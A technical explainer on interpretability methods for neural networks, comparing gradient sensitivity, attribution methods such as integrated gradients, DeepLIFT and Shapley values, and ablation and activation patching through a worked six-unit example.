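A pixel map combines each unit's sensitivity with how strongly the unit responds to each pixel. Suppose the six units of the example form one layer. F has a sensitivity of 1, but it fires at 5 whatever the image, so it adds nothing to the pixel map. A viewer therefore can't tell from a bright patch on a saliency map which hidden units matter, or from a list of sensitive units which part of the photograph they respond to.

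### The sensitivities of the six units

On the cat image, the cat score 2B + 3·min(1, C + D) + 4E + F has these derivatives:

| Unit | Activation | Sensitivity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Nothing uses its activation |
| B | 1 | 2 | Weight of 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | C + D is 2, well above the cap of 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | Same as C |
| E | 0 | 4 | Weight of 4 |
| F | 5 | 1 | Weight of 1 |

A ranked first by size and now gets 0, which is correct because the network doesn't use it. But E ranks first despite being silent, and C and D also get 0, although together they supply 3 of the 10 points. Sensitivity alone therefore can't distinguish C and D from A.

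E's high score also depends on where one takes the derivative. If E is a ReLU neuron, it is probably silent because the sum of its inputs is negative. Setting E to 0.1 by hand would raise the cat score by 0.4. But a slight change to the photograph would leave the sum negative and E at 0. The cat score's derivative is 4 with respect to E's activation but 0 with respect to that sum.

Sensitivity also depends on a unit's scale, but in the opposite direction from magnitude. The rescaling that doubled B's magnitude would halve its sensitivity from 2 to 1. The product of activation and sensitivity stays at 2, which is one reason many researchers rank units by that product instead.

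### What would change the output and what produced it

E illustrates a general objection to sensitivity, which is that it shows what would change the output, and this need not be what produced the output. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a photograph in which yellow flowers partly hide a rooster. Changing the flower pixels could raise the rooster score by revealing more of the bird. A sensitivity map would therefore highlight the flowers, even though they are not evidence of a rooster.

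Samek and colleagues compared sensitivity with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output among the pixels. They ranked the regions of 5,040 images by each method and replaced the top regions with random values, one 9 × 9 patch at a time. The class score fell more slowly when they chose the patches by sensitivity. Deleting words from 4,154 newsgroup posts gave a similar result. These tests favour methods that predict the effects of large changes, because replacing a patch or deleting a word is a large change. They are good evidence that sensitivity is a poor guide to what a decision was based on, but they don't show that it is wrong about small changes.

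### Saturation

C and D illustrate another objection. A function saturates when it flattens out, so that increasing its input further has little or no effect on its output. The derivative there is close to zero, even if the input is what made the output so high. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses nearly the same example, with two inputs of 1 and an output that stops changing once their sum passes 1, so the gradient is zero for both inputs.

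The output can stop responding to small changes in a unit even when no other unit can replace it. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a network with a hidden unit y = 2x and an output capped at 1. When x is 1, y is 2 and the output is at its cap, so its sensitivity to y is 0. But y is the only unit in its layer, and setting it to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Some saturation comes from the choice of target. If p is the softmax probability of a class, its derivative with respect to that class's own logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.006 when p is 0.9938. When a network is confident, the gradients of the probability are therefore small throughout the network, which is a reason to use the logit as the target.

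Using the logit doesn't remove the problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, took thirty random ImageNet photographs and scaled the brightness of each from zero up to its normal level. The probability that the image classifier Inception gave the top class levelled off for all thirty, in most cases by the time the image had reached a fifth of its normal brightness. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that gradients become flat once the network has learned a feature well. If so, sensitivity could miss the features the network has learned best.

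In an example from the same work, Inception labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with high gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, so they weren't needed for the label. At low brightness, the gradients were much larger, and the highest ones were on the camera itself. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, therefore adds up the gradients along the whole path from a dark image to the original.

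### When a small change is the question

Both objections assume that the user wants to know what produced the output. Someone who wants to know what a small intervention would do is asking a different question, and sensitivity answers it directly:

ΔS ≈ Σ (sensitivity of u) · Δaᵤ

Raising E by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the cat score, and raising B by 0.1 adds 0.2. Raising C by 0.1 adds nothing, so its sensitivity of 0 is correct here. E is the unit that requires the smallest adjustment to raise the cat score by a given amount.

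It is hard to know how small a change must be for the derivatives to predict its effect. Lowering C and D by 0.1 each leaves their sum above 1 and the score at 10, as the derivatives predict. Lowering each by 0.6 reduces the sum to 0.8 and the score by 0.6, though the derivatives still predict no change. The usual check is to make the change and compare its effect with the prediction. For example, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) verifies a physics model's derivatives against finite differences, which are the measured effects of small changes.

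### Noisy gradients

A derivative describes a single point, and in a deep network it can be very different at a nearby point. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a ReLU that outputs zero until its input reaches 10. The derivative is 0 at an input of 9.99 and 1 at 10.01, although the output rises only from 0 to 0.01. A deep network has many such thresholds, and a small change to the input can cross several.

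Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, worked out how quickly this gets worse with depth. They considered a neuron with L layers between it and the output, and asked how well its sensitivity on one input correlates with its sensitivity on another. In a plain ReLU network the correlation is

1 / 2ᴸ

which is about 0.001 for a neuron ten layers below the output. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, make a large difference. With these, batch normalisation and a suitable scaling of each layer, the correlation in a network of 100 layers is about 0.7. The analysis covers only networks with random weights, before any training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training. It is still a reason to be careful about ranking the early units of a deep plain network by their gradients on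 one image.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found sharp fluctuations in a trained image classifier. They changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably along the way, while the predicted class stayed the same. Their remedy is to average the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

smoothed sensitivity = (1/n) Σ ∂S/∂x, each computed at x + random noise

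Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The same averaging works for a hidden unit, with ∂S/∂a in place of ∂S/∂x.

It is harder to tell whether the smoothed map is more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because nobody knew the correct ones, and they allow that scattered pixels might matter to the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses the technique but still considers it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model. A clean map is easier to read, but that isn't evidence of its accuracy. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) notes that smoothing leaves the underlying method unchanged, so the smoothed version responds to transformations of the input as the original does.

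Smoothing can reduce saturation, but only if the noise is large enough to move the input off the flat part of the function. Suppose someone adds independent noise directly to C and D. With a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum almost never drops below 1, and both sensitivities stay at 0. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum drops below 1 about 8% of the time, and the average sensitivity of each rises to about 0.24. The result therefore depends on the noise level the researcher chose.

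### Recent work on hidden activations

Researchers who rank the neurons of language models often start from the gradient but don't use it alone. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes turning gradients into scores for each neuron's local influence. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues multiply the gradient by the activation, so a silent neuron like E scores 0.

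*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector. It avoids gradients because they depend on a chosen loss or response and can be noisy. The score needs no target, which makes it easier to compare neurons across languages and datasets. The score alone can't show an effect on safety, so the paper tests for one separately by masking the selected neurons.

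Plain gradients are more common in studies of how a model responds to change. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream to study how defensive training methods affect what a language model learns. The gradient is a local measure, which suits this purpose because training reduces the loss by moving the weights in small steps.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses gradients to find directions in the residual stream that make particular words more likely, now or later in the text. Its "Jacobian lens" starts with the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at an earlier layer. A table of derivatives like this, with many outputs and many inputs, is called a Jacobian. The method averages it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

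J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Combining J with the model's last step, which turns the residual stream into logits, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J and lists the tokens that score highest. The directions come from plain gradients, but the reading also depends on the activation. When the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

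The derivatives only pick out candidate directions, so the researchers also intervened on those directions. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at complex reasoning. A ranking by size could easily have missed these representations because, according to Anthropic's summary, they are smaller in magnitude than others.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) applies the averaged Jacobian to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and finds that a few directions at layer 12 account for most of the effect on the output. It then emphasises those directions before training a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a larger set of learned features, of which only a few are active at once.

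Averaging a Jacobian can cancel out the effect of a direction that raises an output in one context and lowers it in another. This is partly intended in the Jacobian lens, which is meant to show what a direction does in general. But a direction with little average effect could still matter a great deal on individual prompts. The neutrino study avoids the cancellation by averaging JᵀJ, which in effect squares each sensitivity before averaging. It ranks directions this way over 8,000 events and keeps only those it finds again in a separate dataset.

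## Attribution: dividing the output into shares of credit

An attribution method starts from the target quantity S itself, so it can credit C and D with the 3 points that their sensitivities don't capture. If a is the list of activations in a layer and a′ is the list of their values in the reference state, the method divides S(a) − S(a′) into shares.

Dhamdhere and colleagues name three properties that such a division should have:

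- Completeness means that the shares in a layer add up to S(a) − S(a′).
- Linearity applies when the output is a weighted sum of units, such as 2a₁ + 3a₂. The shares should then be 2(a₁ − a₁′) and 3(a₂ − a₂′).
- Insensitivity means that a unit gets 0 if varying its activation never changes the output, or if varying the network's input never changes its activation.

A should therefore get 0 because nothing uses it, and F should get 0 because it fires at 5 on every image. Every method below gives 0 to A, but their scores for F differ.

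### Gradient times activation

The cheapest method multiplies a unit's activation by its sensitivity:

share = a · ∂S/∂a

This is how far the score would fall if someone reduced the activation to zero and the derivative stayed constant throughout. The shares for the six units are 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 5. They add up to only 7 because C and D still get nothing.

If the reference state is not zero, the difference a − a′ replaces the activation a. Researchers who study language models often take a′ from a second prompt and call the method attribution patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a fast approximation to running the model with the activation replaced, but says it is less reliable in deep networks.

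### Integrated gradients

Gradient times activation misses C and D because it uses the derivative at a single point, where their sum is already past the cap. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced for a network's inputs, uses the derivatives at every point between the reference state and the actual one:

share of u = (aᵤ − aᵤ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂aᵤ dt, with the derivative taken at a′ + t(a − a′)

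The integral is the average derivative along a straight line, here from zero to the activations on the cat image. At position t, C and D both equal t, so their sum reaches the cap halfway along. The derivative with respect to either C or D is 3 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, which averages 1.5. The six shares are 0, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 5, which add up to 10.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Over a very short step along the line, the change in the score is the sum, over all units, of each unit's derivative times its change in activation. A unit's share is the sum of its terms over all the steps, so the shares add up to the total change in the score.

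Software has to replace the integral with an average over a limited number of points, so the result is only approximately complete. With ten points at t = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the derivative for C is 3 at the first four and 0 at the last five. At t = 0.5 it is undefined, because the sum is exactly 1. C's share is 1.2 or 1.5, depending on whether the software uses 0 or 3 at that point.

The main argument for integrated gradients is that it satisfies certain axioms, which its inventors took from the economics of cost sharing. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes two of them. One requires that an input get a non-zero share if it differs from its reference value and the output differs too. The other, implementation invariance, requires that the shares be the same for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their layers differ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues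 that without axioms, it is hard to tell whether an odd result comes from the network or from the attribution method.

Several methods might satisfy the same axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies its axioms. The paper gives four new sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. This settles the choice of method only for someone who already wants those axioms.

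### Conductance

Applied to an image, integrated gradients gives shares to pixels. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the chain rule to find how much of that credit flows through each hidden unit, and call the result conductance:

conductance of u = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂aᵤ) · (∂aᵤ/∂xᵢ) dt

Here x is the photograph and x′ is a reference image, usually black, so that the path gradually brightens the photograph. Their program computed this slowly, and they limited one analysis to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shorter form. Each pixel changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, so the sum over pixels is just the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the path:

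conductance of u = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂aᵤ) · (daᵤ/dt) dt

In practice, one brightens the image in steps, multiplies the derivative at each step by the change in activation since the last step, and adds up the products. Conductance is therefore integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, except that the activations follow the path they take as the image brightens, which may not be a straight line.

The route can determine how the credit is divided. Suppose C rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the brightening and D rises during the second half. C's rise alone then reaches the cap, so C gets 3 and D gets 0. If they rise together, each gets 1.5. F gets 0 on either route because it fires at 5 even on the black image and never changes.

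Arora and colleagues distinguish conductance from two variants used in recent work on language models. IG-inputs averages the derivative along the same path and multiplies it by the total change in activation. This approximates conductance well only if the activation changes at a steady rate. Suppose C and D both reach 1 within the first fifth of the path. Their sum passes the cap after a tenth of the path, so the average derivative is 0.3, and IG-inputs credits each with 0.3 instead of 1.5.

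IG-activations keeps the input fixed and changes the activations, as in the straight-line calculation above. To be complete, it has to move all the units in a layer together. If C moved from 0 to 1 while D stayed at 1, the derivative would be 0 throughout and C's share would be 0, which is the effect of removing C on its own.

### Internal influence and three counterexamples

Leino and colleagues proposed a measure called internal influence. In the form that Dhamdhere and colleagues use, it averages the derivative along the path but leaves out the activation:

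internal influence of u = ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂aᵤ dt

The six units get 0, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 4 and 1 along the straight line from zero, so the silent unit E ranks first again. The total is 10 only by coincidence, since doubling B's activation and halving its weight would reduce the total to 9.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the methods on three tiny networks, each with a single hidden unit y between the input x and the output. All three use a reference input of 0. Because y is the only hidden unit, a complete method must give it credit for the entire change in the output.

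| Network | Change in output | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x, output min(y, 1), x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| y = x, output max(y − 1, 0), x = 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | about 0.01 | 0.01 |
| y = −x, output y, x = 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first network is the saturated one from the discussion of sensitivity. Conductance counts the first half of the path, where the derivative is 1 and y rises from 0 to 1. In the second network, the output has only just started to rise, but gradient times activation uses the current slope as if it held all the way down to zero. In the third network, internal influence is correct as a sensitivity, because raising y would raise the output, but it has the wrong sign as a share of credit.

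(Dhamdhere and colleagues print the first output as max(y, 1) and the second input as slightly below 1. Neither version produces the failure they describe, so the table uses the corrected ones.)

These cases are artificial, but Dhamdhere and colleagues also report wrong signs in a real network that classifies the sentiment of reviews.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and the problem of biases

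Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the output without following a path. It starts with the output as the "relevance" of the last neuron and works backwards. At each neuron j, it splits the relevance Rⱼ among the neurons in the layer before, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one input and 1 from another, the first input gets 4 and the second gets 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that, for a linear layer, this basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input. Variants of the rule reduce noise or favour positive contributions.

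Most neurons also add a constant bias, which can distort the shares. Suppose a neuron's two inputs contribute 0.02 and 0.01 and its bias is 10, so its activation is 10.03. If the rule divides the whole activation between the inputs, they get about 6.69 and 3.34, more than 300 times what they contributed. If the second input had contributed −0.01, the shares would be about 20 and −10. The shares become larger relative to the contributions as the inputs' total gets closer to zero.

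The alternative is to treat the bias as the weight on an extra unit whose activation is always 1. The bias then gets a share of 10, and the inputs keep their shares of 0.02 and 0.01. The shares of the ordinary units no longer add up to the output, but a drawing can show the biases' share beside them. This seems less misleading when a large activation has little to do with the input.

Biases also explain the 3 points that gradient times activation failed to assign. A ReLU network could compute the capped term of the cat score as

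3 · min(1, C + D) = 3 − 3 · ReLU(1 − C − D)

On the cat image the ReLU outputs 0, and the 3 points come from a bias. In any ReLU network, gradient times activation adds up to the whole output once the biases are included, which here gives 7 + 3 = 10. But this sum doesn't show the effect of C and D. If both were zero, the ReLU would output 1 and cancel the bias, so the score keeps those 3 points only because C and D hold the ReLU's output at 0. To see this, one has to compare the cat image with a reference state.

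### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the input and a reference and works with the differences. A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the change in a neuron's sum as Δz = Σ wᵢΔaᵢ, with no bias term.

At a nonlinear function, DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule replaces the derivative with a ratio of differences:

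multiplier = Δoutput / Δinput

For the capped term in the cat score, the sum C + D goes from 0 to 2 and the output goes from 0 to 3. The multiplier is the ratio of these changes, 1.5, so C and D get 1.5 each even though the derivative is 0. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as derivatives do, so one backward pass is enough. In a test by Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds and conductance with ten steps took 564 seconds. A second rule, RevealCancel, can treat positive and negative contributions separately, which catches some dependencies that Rescale misses.

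The price is that DeepLIFT's shares depend on how the network is built. Take two units, P = 3 and Q = 1, with zero as the reference, and two ways of combining them:

ReLU(P − 1 − Q) and ReLU(ReLU(P − 1) − Q)

These two expressions are always equal when the activations are never negative, and both equal 1 here. Rescale gives P and Q shares of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. A network that subtracted the second expression from the first would always output 0, yet Rescale would still give P −0.5 and Q 0.5. DeepLIFT can therefore violate the first half of insensitivity. It is less clear whether this matters in practice, since Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje found that Rescale and conductance performed very similarly.

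### RelP

Transformers contain operations that LRP's basic rule doesn't cover. RelP, short for relevance patching, handles them by freezing part of each one. The activation function SiLU, for example, multiplies its input z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1. RelP computes the factor on the actual prompt and treats it as a constant during the backward pass. It does the same for the attention weights, which set how much each head takes from each position, and for the number by which a normalisation layer divides its inputs. Researchers then multiply the resulting gradient by the activation's difference from its reference:

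share = (a − a′) · ∂S_frozen/∂a

At z = 2, SiLU outputs 1.76. Its true derivative there is 1.09, and multiplying this by 2 gives 2.18, which is more than the output. The frozen factor is 0.88, and multiplying that by 2 gives exactly 1.76.

Many recent language models also multiply two activations together inside each MLP block. If these are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but gradient times activation gives 12 to each, or 24 in all. RelP halves the gradient at every such product, so each gets 6. Arora and colleagues prove that the method is complete with this correction when the reference is zero and the layers have no biases. If the reference comes from another prompt, the shares need not add up to the difference between the two outputs, because the frozen factors come from only one of the prompts.

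RelP needs one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. In most of their tests, RelP also found smaller sets of neurons that could reproduce the model's behaviour. But because RelP freezes the attention weights, it gives a unit no credit for changing where a later head attends. In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a unit whose only effect is to help a later head attend to "secretaries" instead of "cars" would get a share of 0.

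### Shapley values

Another way to divide the credit comes from the theory of cooperative games. Suppose a group of players earns a reward together. To find one player's fair share, imagine the players joining in some order and note how much the reward rises when that player joins. The Shapley value is the average of this rise over all possible orders:

share of u = average over orders of [V(units before u, plus u) − V(units before u)]

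where V is the score with only the listed units present. In the six-unit example, with absent units set to zero, C adds 3 points if it joins before D and nothing if it joins afterwards. Half of the orders put C first, so its share is 1.5, and so is D's. B always adds 2, F adds 5, and A and E add nothing. These are the same shares that integrated gradients gives.

Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always agree. If the output is C · D² and both units are at 1, the Shapley values are ½ each, because either unit alone produces nothing. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives ⅓ to C and ⅔ to D, because the output depends more steeply on D.

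Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply the Shapley value to whole networks. They point out that it is the only division of the total that gives nothing to a unit that never makes a difference, gives equal shares to interchangeable units, and, when the target is a sum of several measures, gives each unit the sum of its shares for those measures. It needs no gradients, so V can be accuracy on a test set or the difference in accuracy between groups of people. The shares are also directly comparable across layers. Ghorbani and Zou remove a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images, which stops the flow of information through it but preserves the average signal.

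There are usually too many orders to try them all. Six units have 720, and Ghorbani and Zou wanted to score the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. They estimated the values from random orders and saved time in two ways. Once so few filters remained that the network no longer worked, they stopped measuring and counted further changes as zero. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clear whether it belonged in the top 100. On a smaller network, this second step reduced the samples needed from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters.

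### Which method has which property

The table compares the methods, using the definitions of linearity and completeness from the start of the section. In the last column, "depends" means that F gets 0 credit if its reference value is 5, its value on any real image, but not if its reference value is 0.

| Method | Complete | Linear | Gives F nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | No | If the reference is zero | No |
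| Internal influence | No | No, gives only the weight | No |
| Integrated gradients over a layer | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Conductance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LRP, basic rule | If the biases' share is included | If the reference is zero | No |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| RelP | If the reference is zero and there are no biases | Yes | Depends |
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Depends |

Dhamdhere and colleagues say that internal influence is also linear. But by their own formula, a unit with a weight of 2 should get twice its change in activation, whereas internal influence gives it 2 regardless of that change.

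### The choice of reference state

A complete method divides the difference between two outputs, so its shares depend on the second one as much as the first. For the six units, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on both of these references:

| Reference state | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Average activations | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 2.6 |

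F, which ranked first, now gets zero credit. E gets −0.8 because it is usually slightly active, and its inactivity on this image lowers the score by 0.8 points. With zero as the reference, an inactive unit can never get credit or blame.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, defend zero as the baseline for ReLU networks. They argue that a positive activation shows that a feature is present and zero shows that it is missing, so a neuron at zero should get no credit. This is reasonable for a unit that detects something, like C, but less convincing for F or for the massive activations in language models, which are present whatever the input.

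The average can be a state that no image produces. C and D are 1 on cat images and 0 on all others, so they are never at their average of 0.1. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, which avoids such states by computing DeepLIFT shares against many reference inputs separately and then averaging the shares. The averaged shares add up to the output minus the average output.

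The choice of reference is arbitrary only if the user has no particular comparison in mind. In their work on grammar, Arora and colleagues take the reference from a sentence that differs only in whether its subject is singular or plural, such as one with "The parent" in place of "The parents", so the shares describe what the model does with that difference. Critics object that shares can't be facts about the network if they depend so heavily on an arbitrary choice. This objection is harder to answer for an ordinary photograph, which often has no such natural counterpart.

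### An impossibility theorem

People often use shares of credit to predict what would happen if something changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can be no better than guessing. They consider a user who wants to know how a model's output depends on one input feature near its present value, for example whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise or lower the predicted risk of default. The theorem also applies to hidden units if one treats a layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network. It has five premises:

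1. The method is complete. If there are several references, the shares add up to the output minus the average output over the references.
2. The method is linear, in the sense that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function.
3. At least part of the reference lies outside the range of values that the user is asking about. A black image is usually far enough away.
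4. The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are made of linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this when the chosen behaviour is itself made of linear pieces.
5. The user has only the shares to go on, and wants a rule that works for every model in the class.

Suppose the user's rule raises an alarm when the shares suggest that the output would fall. The theorem compares the rule's lowest rate of correct alarms, over all models where the output does fall, with its highest rate of false alarms, over models where it rises. The first rate can't exceed the second, so by this comparison the rule does no better than tossing a coin.

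An activation's share of the credit doesn't determine whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the output. Suppose an activation a has value 1 and reference value 0. In one model, the output is 2a. In another, the output rises from 0 to 3 at a = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −2, reaching 2 at a = 1. Completeness requires a share of 2 in both models, since both outputs go from 0 to 2, but raising the activation slightly would increase the first output and decrease the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the present value and any share, some model in the class shows that behaviour and gives the activation that share. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many.

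Premises 4 and 5 are the easiest to dispute. Training doesn't pick at random from all the functions a network could represent, and trained networks might be regular enough for shares to be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that even for the very simple models axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and the reference meets some conditions, the share and the slope differ in sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also tested trained networks on eight datasets, and integrated gradients and SHAP (a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for inputs) performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. For the image networks, plain gradients did no better.

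*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for methods that give credit to groups. In the example, the pair C and D accounts for exactly 3 points when the reference is zero, and only the split between them is in doubt. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that some closely track others, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

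The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues leaves several things standing. Complete methods still divide the difference from the reference correctly, and on a linear model the shares also reveal the slope. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient is reliable, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove this too. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

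1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features need roughly 20,000 runs.

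## Ablation: what changes when an activation is removed or replaced

Since shares of credit can't be relied on to predict the effect of a change, the direct way to find out is to make the change and look. To ablate a unit, a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the unit's activation a with a substitute a*, lets every later layer recompute, and compares the outputs:

ablation effect = S(with a) − S(with a*)

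A positive effect means the target quantity fell. Unlike a derivative, this measurement is exact for the replacement the researcher made, however far the new value is from the old one. But each unit needs its own run. A network also can't run with a number missing, so the researcher has to choose a substitute, and the result depends on that choice.

### Five substitutes

Researchers commonly choose among five values to put in the unit's place.

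| Substitute | Question it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What does the network lose if the unit falls silent? | Some units are never near zero |
| Mean over a dataset | What is the effect of this input's departure from the usual value? | The mean can fall between the values that the unit really takes |
| Value on a paired input | Which units carry the difference between these two inputs? | The value is real but may contradict the other activations |
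| Value on a random other input | How much depends on the unit having the value for this input and not some other? | The value can bring in details of an unrelated input |
| The constant that does least damage | How well could the rest of the network do without information from the unit? | The network may never produce this value |

The next table gives the drop in the cat score for each of the six units. The paired input is a dog image on which B is 1, F is 5 and the other four units are 0, so its cat score is 7.

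| Unit | Zero | Mean | Value on the dog image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| F | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns give the right result for A. F ranks first when the substitute is zero, but F is 5 on every image, so setting it to zero creates a state that never otherwise occurs in the network. Zeroing the massive activations in language models has the same problem. When the substitute is the mean, B ranks first and E gets −0.8, the same as its share of credit when average activations were the reference.

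In the last column, no single replacement lowers the cat image's score, even though it is 3 points higher than the dog image's. If C takes its value from the dog image, D still supplies the 3 points, and vice versa. The score drops only if both are replaced. Replacing only one also leaves one at 0 and the other at 1, which no image produces because C and D both fire only on cats.

The replacement value depends on which other image is drawn at random, so researchers average the effect over many draws. Here the averages match the column for the mean, because the score is a straight-line function of B, E and F when the other units are held fixed. If the function is curved, the average effect can differ from the effect of substituting the mean.

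None of the columns adds up to the score of 10 or to the 3-point gap between the cat and the dog. Each ablation effect measures the result of a separate change, so the effects shouldn't be expected to satisfy completeness.

### What the second input holds fixed

Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, causal tracing or causal mediation analysis, replaces an activation with its value on a chosen second input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The model's activations also record that the text is in English, that it states a fact and that the fact concerns a location. Setting an activation to zero will damage the model's output if the activation matters for any of these.

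Taking the substitute activations from a second prompt lets the researcher choose what to vary. If they come from "The Louvre is in", the language and the type of fact stay the same, and an effect points to units that process the landmark. If they come from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays the same but the language changes. If the two prompts end in "the city of" and "the country of", an effect points to units that determine which attribute of the landmark the model retrieves.

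However, patching gives a score of 0 to units that behave alike on both prompts, which is why F gets 0 in the last column. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the units that tell the two people apart, but it will miss any that only establish that the answer is a country. A patching result therefore applies to the contrast between two particular inputs, and a picture based on it should name both.

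Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over zero and mean ablation in most situations, partly because it tends to keep the network closer to its normal states. They consider mean ablation only slightly more principled than zero ablation. But patching needs a suitable second input, which isn't always available. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. It takes its input pairs from human preference data, where each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, and suggests zero ablation when no such pair exists.

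### Damaging a good run and restoring a damaged one

Patching can go in either direction. In the calculation above, the network processed the cat image and one activation came from the dog image. This damages a good run, and Heimersheim and Nanda call it noising. The reverse, denoising, runs the network on the dog image and inserts one activation from the cat image.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the restoring version in three runs:

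1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one.

If the third run moves the answer back towards "Paris", the component carries something that matters for the answer. A common way to express the result is as a fraction of the gap:

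fraction restored = (S_patched − S_corrupted) / (S_clean − S_corrupted)

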